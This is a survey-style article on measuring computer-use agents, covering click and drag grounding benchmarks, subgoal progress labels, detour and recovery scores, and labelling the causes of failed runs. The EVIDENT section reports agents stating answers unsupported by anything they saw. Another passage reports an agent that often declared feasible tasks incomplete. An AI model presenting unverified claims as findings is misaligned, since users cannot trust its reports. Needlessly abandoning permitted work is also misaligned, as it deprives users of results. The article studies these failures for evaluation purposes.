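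When the general models failed on regions, they usually found the right text but drew its edges inaccurately. Fable and Opus drew boxes that were too large in 26.1% of cases, while Sol cut off part of the target in 39.6%. An agent that uses Sol to select text would probably miss letters at the ends of the selection.

High averages hide weak spots elsewhere too. Fable found every cell and header in the spreadsheet part but only 78.1% of the handles for resizing rows. In the professional part, icons were 38.0% of the items but accounted for 57.3% of the errors made by four leading models.

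### When the coordinates use the wrong scale

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 3.1% on PointerBench, largely because it usually gave coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, although the prompt asked for pixels. When Sacco and colleagues converted its answers, its score rose to 78.1%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's. Conversion also raised Qwen3.8 Max's score from 2.8% to 55.4%.

For example, a button at pixel (820, 600) is at about (801, 781) on the 0–1000 scale. If the scoring program wrongly reads those numbers as pixels, the click falls below the bottom of the screen, which is 768 pixels high.

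Converting the coordinates takes one line of code. As with the badly formatted answers in Sphinx, a capability profile should score grounding on the converted coordinates and count the wrong scale as an instruction-following error.

The general models all had to answer in pixel coordinates, while each specialist used its own usual format, so the two groups weren't tested in quite the same way. Other low scores on the leaderboard may have a similar cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.2%, lower than the 0.3% for always clicking the center of the screen. Before reporting a score that low, an evaluator should plot a few dozen predicted points on their screenshots.

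Any comparison also has to use the same amount of reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 51.6% with reasoning off and 72.7% at the medium setting. Fable's score changed by only 1.4 points between the low and medium settings.

### Dragging, selecting and drawing

A single point can't describe a drag, which needs a start and an end. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUActSpot, a benchmark for such actions. The researchers built it partly because they had seen GPT-5.4 fail at these actions in real tasks. They made its 206 items by hand, covering ordinary controls, text, tables, drawing canvases and photographs. Each item requires a click, a drag or a longer path. Three people who hadn't written the items tried them, and the researchers removed any that people couldn't complete.

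Each item has one or more correct regions, and the scoring rules depend on the action. To select a phrase, the model can drag from either end, so it only needs a point in each region. To follow an arrow, it must reach the regions in order. Some items have banned regions, and a single point there fails the item. Without banned regions, a model could pass by scattering points across the screen.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | CUActSpot average | Controls | Text | Tables | Canvas | Photographs |
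|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 63.6% | 73.7% | 43.8% | 87.5% | 65.6% | 47.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.3% | 46.9% | 68.8% | 39.1% | 52.4% |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 26.3% | 44.4% | 44.7% | 34.4% | 68.8% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 15.4% | 23.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 26.3% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.8% |

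The two best models on ScreenSpot-Pro are the two worst on CUActSpot. OpenCUA-32B beats GPT-5.4 on text and photographs, but that isn't strong evidence of a difference. The text scores change in steps of about three points, which suggests that there are only about 32 text items and that the two models' scores differ by one item.

The lowest scores in the table probably don't reflect poor aim. On PointerBench, which has no drag tasks, MAI-UI-8B averaged 51.3% and the smaller OpenCUA-7B 47.3%. On CUActSpot, OpenCUA-7B scored 39.8%, far above MAI-UI-8B's 15.3%. Most likely, MAI-UI-8B can place a single click but rarely produces a usable drag. To check, an evaluator could ask the model for the start and end of each drag as two separate clicks.

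Zhang and colleagues' own model, Phi-Ground-Any-4B, also did well, partly because they trained it on the kinds of action that the benchmark tests. When they trained it further on clicks in common applications, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, but its CUActSpot score fell from 44.4% to 36.5%. A team that chose models by ScreenSpot-Pro alone would have counted the further training as an improvement.

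### What happens before and after the click

All these tests start with a correct instruction and end with one action. In a real run, the agent first has to decide what to click, and clicking accurately doesn't help if it chooses the wrong button. Most grounding items also guarantee that the target is on the screen. VenusBench-GD is an exception because it includes some instructions that can't be carried out, which the model should refuse.

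Suppose an agent tries to widen a spreadsheet column, misses the dividing line by two pixels and selects the column instead. PointerBench would score this as a failure without testing whether the agent then notices the highlighted column and recovers by trying again, or starts typing and overwrites the data. Sacco and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out planning and recovery, and they warn against treating its scores as a complete measure of an agent.

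Evaluators could test part of this by showing the model the screen that followed each of its misses and asking what to do next. For the spreadsheet, the right answer is to try the dividing line again.

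## Measuring capabilities inside full runs

An evaluator can measure capabilities during a full run by splitting the task into subgoals and judging whether each step advanced one.

### Labeling the steps

*OSWorld-Pro*, which NVIDIA researchers released in September 2026, has unusually clear rules for doing this. For every step, an annotator answers four questions in order:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
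2. Is that subgoal feasible in the current environment?
3. Did the step make observable progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it for the first time?

If the subgoal isn't feasible, the answers to the last two questions must be "no".

The annotation guide uses the example of opening a presentation, adding a slide at the end, giving it the title "Closing remarks" and saving the file under a new name. Each of those is a subgoal. An invented run might get the labels below, with all four subgoals feasible:

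| Step | Subgoal | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-click the file | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Click the last slide's thumbnail | Add slide | Yes | No |
| Click "New Slide" | Add slide | Yes | Yes |
| Click just outside the title box | Set title | No | No |
| Click the title box | Set title | Yes | No |
| Type "Closing remarks" | Set title | Yes | Yes |
| Scroll up to check the other slides | Set title | No | No |
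| Press Ctrl+S | Save under new name | No | No |

The agent completed three of the four subgoals, and five of its eight steps made progress. The labels also show that it missed the title box once and recovered, then failed the task because it saved the file under the old name.

The scrolling step gets a "no" because, under the guide, checking usually counts as progress only if it reveals a problem or changes what the agent should do next. A careful agent can therefore have a lower progress rate than a careless one, and evaluators shouldn't read the rate as a measure of skill alone.

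### Turning subgoals into a score

The simplest score is the share of subgoals completed, which is 3/4 in the example. AgentBoard reported progress on hand-written subgoals, and *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lists several other benchmarks that score key states or checklists.

The method of averaging can change the result. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into smaller checks. Suppose a task has one checkpoint with a single check, which the agent passes, and another with four checks, of which it passes three. The benchmark's three partial scores would be:

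- 0.50 if a checkpoint counts only when every check in it passes
- 0.875 if the evaluator takes the share passed within each checkpoint and averages the two
- 0.80 if the evaluator simply counts checks

The success rate would be zero. A report that gives "partial credit" without the formula is hard to interpret.

Finer subgoals provide more detail but take longer to write and check. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) typically uses three to six equally weighted subgoals per task. It also sensibly accounts for circumstances outside the agent's control. In one task, the agent has to give a video some of the user's coins, but if none are available, it gets full credit for confirming that.

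Evaluators also have to decide when to check. *OSWorld 2.0* checks only the machine's final state, in no fixed order, so it accepts any route to the result. But it can't distinguish an agent that never added a slide from one that added it and later deleted it. *OSWorld-Pro* counts a subgoal as completed if any step completed it, so an agent could get credit for work it later ruined. A team that has the resources for both should use step labels to diagnose failures and a final check to decide whether the task succeeded.

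### How OSWorld-Pro was built

*OSWorld-Pro* contains 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, or about 9.2 per task. Of the tasks, 117 use less common applications, 109 require at least four applications, and 79 run on unusual versions of Linux or its desktop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted the subgoals, and people corrected them.

The researchers kept only tasks whose subgoals must be completed in a fixed order. This makes it easier to tell which subgoal a step serves, but excludes tasks such as completing a form whose fields can be filled in any order.

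People then labeled recorded runs, producing 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours. A reviewer labeled each run before seeing the annotator's labels, and sent the annotator's labels back if the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps. The table gives the initial agreement between annotators and reviewers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It also compares people with the best LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, using the average of F1 for "yes" and "no" labels, out of 100.

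| Label | Agreement between people | People's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognizing a completed subgoal but much worse at recognizing an infeasible one. People marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases and the judge did so in 5.1%, so it missed at least two-thirds of the cases people marked. More reasoning didn't help, as the judge marked the subgoal infeasible in 9.7% of cases with reasoning turned off.

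Feasibility is hard to judge because a missing menu option might be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened yet. People also agreed less about feasibility. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Scores from its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched people's scores slightly less well on whether an agent had verified its results enough, which is partly a matter of opinion.

The judge's score of 94.3 for completion somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the researchers scored each label only where the judge had got the preceding one right. More fairly measured, it was right about whether the agent completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. That is good enough for comparing shares of subgoals, but less reassuring for whole tasks. If errors were independent, the judge would make at least one mistake in about 43% of tasks with 9.2 subgoals. Errors probably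 cluster in difficult runs, so the true figure should be lower.

An LLM judge is still the only practical choice for most teams. Annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged the whole set for about $250. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $15 and judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly. The method sends all of a run's screenshots in a single request, which only the GPT-5.6 models could handle.

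### What near-equal totals hid

The researchers ran 14 models once each and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the results. A task counted as complete if the agent achieved every subgoal that people had marked as feasible, a criterion that avoids using the judge's weakest label. The table's rows for clicks, drags and keys show how often each type of step made progress towards a feasible subgoal.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
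|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 76.7% | 77.7% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| Feasible subgoals completed | 91.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| Clicks | 86.3% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| Drags and pointer moves | 41.0% | 74.3% | 44.9% | 57.3% |
| Keyboard | 89.2% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 73.1% |
| Steps per task | 98.8 | 67.1 | 108.7 | 60.2 |
| Steps per completed subgoal | 8.7 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Steps per infeasible subgoal | 32.2 | 12.1 | 39.8 | 26.8 |

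With 305 tasks, a completion rate near 76% has a margin of error of almost five points, so the four models are practically tied on completion. But Opus 4.8 was far better than Opus 4.7 at dragging and moving the pointer, took about a third fewer steps, and gave up on infeasible subgoals much sooner.

Sonnet 5's keyboard steps made progress more often than Luna's (93.0% vs. 73.1%), but Sonnet needed more steps per completed subgoal (9.9 vs. 5.6). Sonnet also spent about 13 more steps on each infeasible subgoal. A team paying for every step would probably prefer Luna, which cost $0.51 per task compared with Sonnet's $2.47.

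Luna completed the most subgoals of the four but the fewest tasks, so its failed runs tended to come close to finishing. If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals and untouched subgoals count as incomplete, Luna left about 27% of the subgoals in its failed tasks undone, compared with about 60% for Opus 4.8. Fixing small omissions might therefore help Luna more than Opus 4.8.

The rows for clicks, drags and keys aren't capability scores, because an action type isn't a capability. In the presentation example, pressing Ctrl+S would lower the agent's keyboard score even though it pressed the keys correctly. The agent would have either misunderstood the request or forgotten that the file needed a new name.

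The improvement in drags and pointer moves is ambiguous for a similar reason. The NVIDIA researchers plausibly suggest that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 specifically on pointer behavior, but Opus 4.7 may simply have made more pointless moves, since moving the pointer without clicking often changes nothing. In the human-labeled runs, which came from another agent, pointer moves were 2.3% of actions and there were almost no drags. If Opus 4.7 behaved similarly, the row mostly reflects pointer moves, and the improvement may have little to do with better aim. The small share would also explain why such a large improvement barely affected the total.

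Step size also affects these rates, because one step can contain several actions and an agent that does more in each step has more chances to spoil it. Luna made progress in a smaller share of its steps than Sonnet (77.7% versus 85.5%) but still completed subgoals in fewer steps, so its successful steps must have achieved more.

An evaluator needs further evidence to link an action type to a capability. MiniMax M3's clicks made progress only 39.0% of the time, and when the researchers examined its runs, they found that it often missed the intended target, such as the button that closes a window. This supports a diagnosis of poor grounding. A low score on an isolated grounding test using the same screens would support it further.

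The judge's errors also limit these comparisons. Its progress labels were much less reliable than people's, so a difference of a few points between action types means little. If the judge also decided which subgoals were infeasible, the last row of the table covers only the minority of infeasible subgoals that it identified.

### Scoring a capability only where the agent needed it

In the runs that people labeled for *OSWorld-Pro*, agents never attempted 23.1% of the subgoals. Counting those subgoals as failures would give a misleading measure of the skills they require.

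In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) use "exposure" to mean that a run reaches the point where a capability is needed. They recommend reporting the overall success rate, the share of runs that reach that point, and the success rate among those runs.

In one of their tests, an agent had to find a piece of information and reuse it several actions later. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, which looks like poor memory. But it found the information in only 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of them. As long as an agent can't succeed without reaching the point, the three rates are related by

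success rate = share that reached the point × success rate among those

or 5/15 = 6/15 × 5/6. Nine of the ten failures happened before there was anything to remember, so work on memory would have been mostly wasted.

The runs that failed earlier still count in the overall success rate. Shao and colleagues call the method "diagnostic rather than corrective". It also quickly reduces the number of usable runs. If 5 of 6 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 36% to almost 100%.

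A larger sample won't correct for different agents reaching the step being measured in different tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 50 easy and 50 hard tasks that end with saving a file in the right format. The table counts only runs that reached the save dialog.

| | Easy tasks saved correctly | Hard tasks saved correctly | All tasks saved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 36 of 40 (90%) | None reached | 36 of 40 (90%) |
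| Agent D | 43 of 45 (96%) | 20 of 45 (44%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |

Agent D was better than Agent C at saving files in the easy tasks, and its average is lower only because it also reached the save dialog in hard ones. The strongest agents are the most likely to have their averages lowered this way, since they get furthest in difficult tasks.

One remedy is to compare agents only on tasks where both reached the point being measured. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a similar idea to compare different moments within runs. Short runs drop out of later measurements, so it also analyzes a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns.

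Another is to start every agent at the same point. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes dividing a long task into stages and starting the agent at each one with the earlier work already done. The score for stage i is

qᵢ = Pr(Sᵢ = 1 | S₍<ᵢ₎ = 1, I)

Here Sᵢ = 1 means the agent passes stage i, S₍<ᵢ₎ = 1 means the earlier stages are complete, and I is the prepared starting point, including the history the agent can see. Every agent then attempts every stage. The drawback, as with isolated tests, is that the situation is tidier than in a real run.

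The evaluator should define the point before looking at the results. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) is a useful example. It tests agents that must investigate before taking an important action, and it reports separately how often an agent acts too early and how often it succeeds when it acts after finishing the investigation. If it reported only the second rate, an agent that nearly always acted too early could look excellent based on the few runs where it didn't.

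### WindowsWorld: progress without completion

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 181 tasks in 17 Windows applications. Most tasks involve several applications, such as cropping an image and emailing it. The feasible tasks have about five checkpoints each, and the progress score is the share of these that an LLM judge finds were reached in the run. The judge agreed well with people on 518 checkpoints (kappa 0.87). Most of its mistakes happened when a window hid the relevant part of the screen.

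The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with screenshots and accessibility text, made 50.32% progress on average but completed only 20.44% of the tasks. The completion rate includes 12 deliberately infeasible tasks that the progress average leaves out. Without them the rate barely changes, to 20.7% (35 of 169 tasks). The models date from late 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

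Li and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that agents complete subgoals but fail to bring the work to a successful conclusion. Much of it would appear anyway. If a task had five checkpoints in sequence and the agent passed each with probability 0.78 after passing the previous one, its average progress would be

(0.78 + 0.78² + 0.78³ + 0.78⁴ + 0.78⁵) / 5 ≈ 50%

and it would finish 0.78⁵, or about 29%, of the tasks. That leaves only about eight points for any special difficulty at the end.

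The runs also tended to go wrong early. When Gemini 3 Flash worked from screenshots alone on tasks involving several applications, it missed one of the first three checkpoints in 70.8% of runs.

Tight step limits may explain some of the remaining gap. Straightforward tasks across several applications take an expert at least 18 actions on average, and agents had 25 steps. An agent that made a few mistakes could run out just before finishing, although it could save steps by combining actions.

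Without extra agent software, no model recognized more than 3 of the 12 infeasible tasks (25%). An agent from the automation company UiPath scored 50% on them, but it often declared tasks incomplete and succeeded on only 4.64% of the whole benchmark. As with the refusal tests for planning, a high score on infeasible tasks means little unless the agent also completes feasible ones.

### GraceBench: detours, loops and recovery

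Two agents can complete the same subgoals even though one goes straight to each and the other wanders. GraceBench, the phone benchmark in *How GUI Agents Fail*, measures how agents get from one subgoal to the next. The researchers mapped ten Android apps as graphs with 2,909 screens and 3,116 observed transitions. For each of 169 tasks, they marked the part of the graph that leads to the goal, including alternative routes.

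An AI evaluator then uses video of each run to place every step on the graph. A step can follow a valid route, change nothing, leave the route or return to it. People checked the labels on 3,487 steps. Agreement was reasonable, with kappas of 0.80 for leaving the route, 0.77 for returning and 0.87 for loops.

The researchers ran eleven models on every task, once with a short goal and once with step-by-step instructions, for 3,718 runs in total. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51.24% contained at least one detour or loop. The extra steps may not matter to someone who only wants a song played, but in some apps a wrong tap can send a message or place an order.

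Step-by-step instructions reduced the average share of off-route steps by about five percentage points but didn't clearly change how often the agents succeeded. The agents completed 639 of 1,859 runs with those instructions and 655 with short goals.

For recovery, each detour gets a score of 1 divided by the number of steps the agent took to return, or 0 if it never returned. An agent that returned from one detour after one step, from another after two steps, and never from a third would have a recovery score of (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The table shows results with step-by-step instructions.

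| Model | Tasks completed | Steps off the route | Detours ending in a return | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 12.2% | 56.5% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.6% | 0.56 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 16.6% | 33.1% | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 51.5% | 78.9% | 0.60 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the eleven models and the lowest recovery score. The paper treats this as a hidden weakness, but the low score could come from the same effect that made Agent D look bad at saving files. The recovery score covers only the times an agent has left the route. UI-TARS left it constantly, so many of its detours may have been easy to undo, while Sol may have strayed mainly in situations that were hard to escape. The paper's appendix notes that recovery scores depend on the difficulty of the errors an agent happens to make.

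A fairer test would start every model on the same wrong screen and measure whether it got back to the right one. Until someone runs that test, the recovery scores are weak evidence that Sol recovers worse than UI-TARS.

Returning to the route also doesn't guarantee success. In comparable runs, agents that returned within three decisions completed the task 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for those that didn't. Recovering quickly seems to help, although agents may return sooner when their mistakes are less serious.

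Some of these measures are more reliable than others. The researchers repeatedly split the tasks in half and ranked the models on each half. With step-by-step instructions, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.95 for the share of steps off the route but only 0.58 for the number of steps needed to recover. An evaluator with few tasks can therefore trust the first measure more.

### EVIDENT: answers the agent didn't verify

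Some tasks end with an answer instead of a changed file or setting. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent reported that WebMD recognizes burnout as a real medical condition, but the agent had seen only a page of loosely related search results, none of which contained that statement.

To catch such answers, the researchers listed the facts that the agent had to see for each of 220 tasks on live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For a question about a protection plan, the list might include the plan's price and coverage, but not which pages to visit. They scored three increasingly strict conditions: whether the answer appeared to complete the task, whether the agent had also seen the required facts, and whether those facts supported the answer's main claims. The paper calls this last property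 "grounding", which here does not mean finding elements on a screen.

An agent using Gemini 3 Flash appeared to succeed in 83.2% of the tasks but met all three conditions in only 48.6%. In 12.7% of the tasks, it appeared to succeed without seeing the required facts. In another 21.8%, it saw the facts but made claims that went beyond them.

The English results show that agents differ in how much of their apparent success holds up:

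| Model | Appears successful | Also saw the facts | Claims also supported | Supported share of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% | 73% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1% | 51.4% | 45.7% | 80% |

Claude appeared to succeed more often than GPT-5.4, but its claims were supported less often. MolmoWeb has the best figure in the last column, but it completed the fewest tasks, which may have been the easier ones. On the Korean tasks, only 29% of its claims were supported.

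On a separate rubric, Gemini passed 94.1% of the English tasks for understanding the user's intent but only 55.9% for supporting its answer with evidence from the site, so misunderstanding the request doesn't seem to be the main problem. A written test of goal understanding wouldn't measure how well the agent supports its answers.

The standard is deliberately strict, so a correct answer can still fail because the agent didn't check it. That makes sense for prices and availability, which change, but it may be too harsh when an agent combines what it saw with common sense. Telling Gemini not to rely on its own knowledge didn't help. Its fully supported successes in English fell from 55.7% to 48.6%, and its apparent successes fell even more.

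The main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, agreed with people on 91.3% of 126 runs. It first writes down the text and visual details in the screenshots, then compares the agent's answer with those notes. Judgments based on the notes agreed with people 89–97% of the time, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58–72% when the judge worked directly from the images. The notes can also introduce errors. In one case, the judge rejected an answer supported by a product photo because its notes left out the relevant details.

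## Labelling the causes of failed runs

Progress rates and detour counts show where a run went off course, but often not why. To find out why, someone has to read the failed runs and give each one a cause. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Confirm that the agent really failed, and that the fault wasn't in the verifier or the task.
2. Find the first decisive error, meaning the earliest one that cost the agent the task.
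3. Assign a label from a written list.
4. Have a second person or model label the same runs without seeing the first labels.
5. Report how often the two agree.

### Choosing the error and the list of labels

The most visible error often results from an earlier one. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes an agent that had to install a code-editor extension from a file. After an early mistake, it looked for the install option in the wrong menu and eventually abandoned its plan. A labeler who noticed only the search would conclude that the agent didn't know the menus.

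*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by strictly defining the root cause as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and that was taken while the task was still solvable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule and also checks what would have happened without the error.

The alternative is to label the error that did the most damage. That may be closer to what a developer wants to fix, but two labelers can easily disagree about which error it was. Some runs also have several serious errors, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows more than one failure-inducing step per run. A reasonable compromise is to count the first decisive error as the cause and list the others separately.

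The list of labels should come from reading real failures. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts independently labeled 50 runs and revised the categories until they reached consensus. They agreed more easily on failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that didn't match the agent's report, than on failures of judgment.

Broad labels are easier to apply but can hide differences between failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compares eight broad categories with much more specific groups on the same 961 failures, and finds distinct problems inside several of the broad categories. One specific problem is an agent that keeps planning the right call but never makes it. Labelling this "incomplete work" would be accurate but wouldn't help a developer much.

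The three AppAgent failures from Sphinx show how much the list of causes matters. Ran and colleagues tested AppAgent on 163 tasks that need no login. With GPT-4o it completed 8.0% of them, or 11.0% when it could first explore each app and write notes. They read some of the failed runs and found three causes. The last two columns of the table show how the failures would probably fit the lists from two 2026 studies discussed below.

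| What happened | Ran and colleagues | July 2026 audit | June 2026 memory study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped the blank area beside "Continue" | Grounding | Grounding, or feedback if it kept tapping without noticing | Grounding error |
| Opened a news article after finishing the task | Planning | Verification and feedback | Cognitive failure |
| Added stray characters, so the software couldn't read the action | Instruction following | Tool arguments | No matching label |

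Ran and colleagues didn't count how many failures had each cause, so their examples don't show which problem was most common.

### How often a recorded failure is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether it is safe to skip the first step and trust the verifier. It audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

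GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately read each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 and another 30 on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. A majority vote settled the remaining disagreements.

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | Verifier errors | Broken tasks | Unclear |
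|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, 10.7% because of verifier errors and 4.7% because of broken tasks. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but the verifier rejected the answer. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

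Errors on this scale can noticeably change a success rate. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks according to the verifier. At the audit's rates, about 4.3 of its 40 failures would actually be successes and 1.9 would be broken tasks, so its success rate would rise from 60% to 64.3/98.1, or about 65.5%. This assumes every recorded success is genuine, which the audit didn't test.

The 15.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples from individual benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks. The estimate also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups found 20.2% wrong.

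But other evidence also suggests that OSWorld's scripts reject valid work. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) tests a judge that picks the best of several attempts at a task. The judge's choice seemed wrong on 35 OSWorld tasks, but people who inspected those tasks found only 12 real mistakes. In the others, the script had accepted only one predefined solution.

Dong and colleagues also had the two models judge the runs without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 verifier errors, down from 14, and Claude detected 6, down from 10. An evaluator who saves only the actions and the agent's written reasoning will therefore miss many runs that the verifier wrongly marked as failed.

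### What caused the genuine failures

For the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues labeled the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful:

| Group | Cause | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (43 runs, 35.2%) | Repeated planning with no workable alternative | 20 |
| | Violated the task's requirements | 18 |
| | Relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
| Execution and grounding (17 runs, 13.9%) | Wrong position or control | 9 |
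| | Invalid tool arguments or unavailable action | 6 |
| | Lost earlier information | 2 |
| Verification and feedback (48 runs, 39.3%) | Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 |
| | Stopped too early | 8 |
| | Missing or incorrect check | 4 |
| Other or ambiguous (14 runs, 11.5%) | | 14 |

Verification and planning failures account for far more runs than execution and grounding failures. Verification leads mainly because of one label, repeating a useless action, which covers 36 of the group's 48 runs.

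Some of those 36 runs may have begun with a missed click, since a labeler using this list can blame the agent for not noticing the miss rather than for its aim. If all 36 had started that way, grounding errors could account for as many as 45 of the 122 failures. The true number is probably much lower. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results", so it seems to have clicked accurately on a button that didn't help.

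Dong and colleagues suggest finding such runs automatically by searching for repeated actions that don't change the screen. That would need no model, but they haven't tested it, and a slow page could cause false alarms. Most of the audited runs come from a collection published in 2025, so the distribution may not apply to current agents.

Hu and colleagues found a similarly small role for grounding in more recent models. They labeled 619 failures by six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on long tasks in a simulated office worker's computer:

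- Perception, such as misreading a quantity or the state of a program, caused 36.1%.
- Termination caused 23.5%.
- Planning caused 21.2%.
- Execution caused 19.1%, including 6.0% in which the agent chose the right target but missed it.

More than half of the runs in the termination group are labelled as having used up their allowed steps. That label describes how a run ended more than why, so the other causes are probably more common than these figures suggest.

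### One label or several

A single label per run makes the percentages add up to 100, but it leaves out anything that went wrong later. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, a study from June, allowed several. They wanted to know which mistakes an agent avoids, and which it makes more often, when it can see screenshots from earlier tasks. They used four labels:

- **Cognitive failure** means misunderstanding the goal, the next step or whether the task is finished.
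- **Visual state misunderstanding** means misreading what is on the screen, such as believing a menu is open when it is closed.
- **Hidden operation blindness** means not finding a command that isn't visible, such as one inside a menu or available only through a keyboard shortcut.
- **Grounding error** means choosing the right target but missing it.

The judge, a model running in OpenAI's Codex software, could assign the grounding label only if the agent's written reasoning named the correct target. This is a good rule because it stops the judge from counting every misplaced click as poor aim.

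The mix of causes differed sharply between benchmarks. With GPT-5.4-mini and no memory, the judge found grounding errors in 70.0% of WebForge's web tasks but only 27.5% of OSWorld's desktop tasks. It found hidden operation blindness in 8.0% of the WebForge tasks and 67.1% of the OSWorld tasks. Choi and colleagues plausibly attribute these differences to the small, crowded targets on web pages and the many menus in desktop software.

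On AgentNetBench, the most common label was visual state misunderstanding, at 45.1%. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it covers single actions, whereas a whole task on OSWorld can take up to 50 steps, each of which could result in a label.

The next table shows how memory changed the results on OSWorld. AGMem, the researchers' own method, stores small screenshots cropped around the relevant part of the screen and retrieves only those related to the current step.

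| | No memory | Full screenshots | AGMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots made the agent slightly more successful, but hidden operation blindness and grounding errors became more common.

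Choi and colleagues told the judge to divide by all tasks, including the successful ones, so a higher success rate tends to lower every row even if the agent still fails in the same ways. As a share of failed tasks, only visual misunderstandings clearly changed with AGMem, falling from about 89% to 44%, while grounding errors fell from about 34% to 31%.

Nearly every failed task also received the cognitive label, so it does little to distinguish failures. An evaluator who allows several labels should mark one as the first decisive error and report percentages of failed runs.

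### How reliable the labels are

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-5.5 and Claude agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts in Dong and colleagues' audit. Because most runs were genuine failures, chance would have produced about 75% agreement, so kappa was (0.927 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or about 0.71. Kappa for causes was only 0.41. The models disagreed on the verdict in 11 runs, and in another 63 they agreed on the verdict but disagreed on the cause.

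A single agreement figure can make cause labels look more reliable than they are. Hu and colleagues had second annotators label 30% of the runs from three of their agents, but they report agreement only on whether each run succeeded (kappa 0.77–0.88), not on the causes of failure. Evaluators should report agreement separately for whether the run succeeded, which step was decisive, and which cause was assigned.

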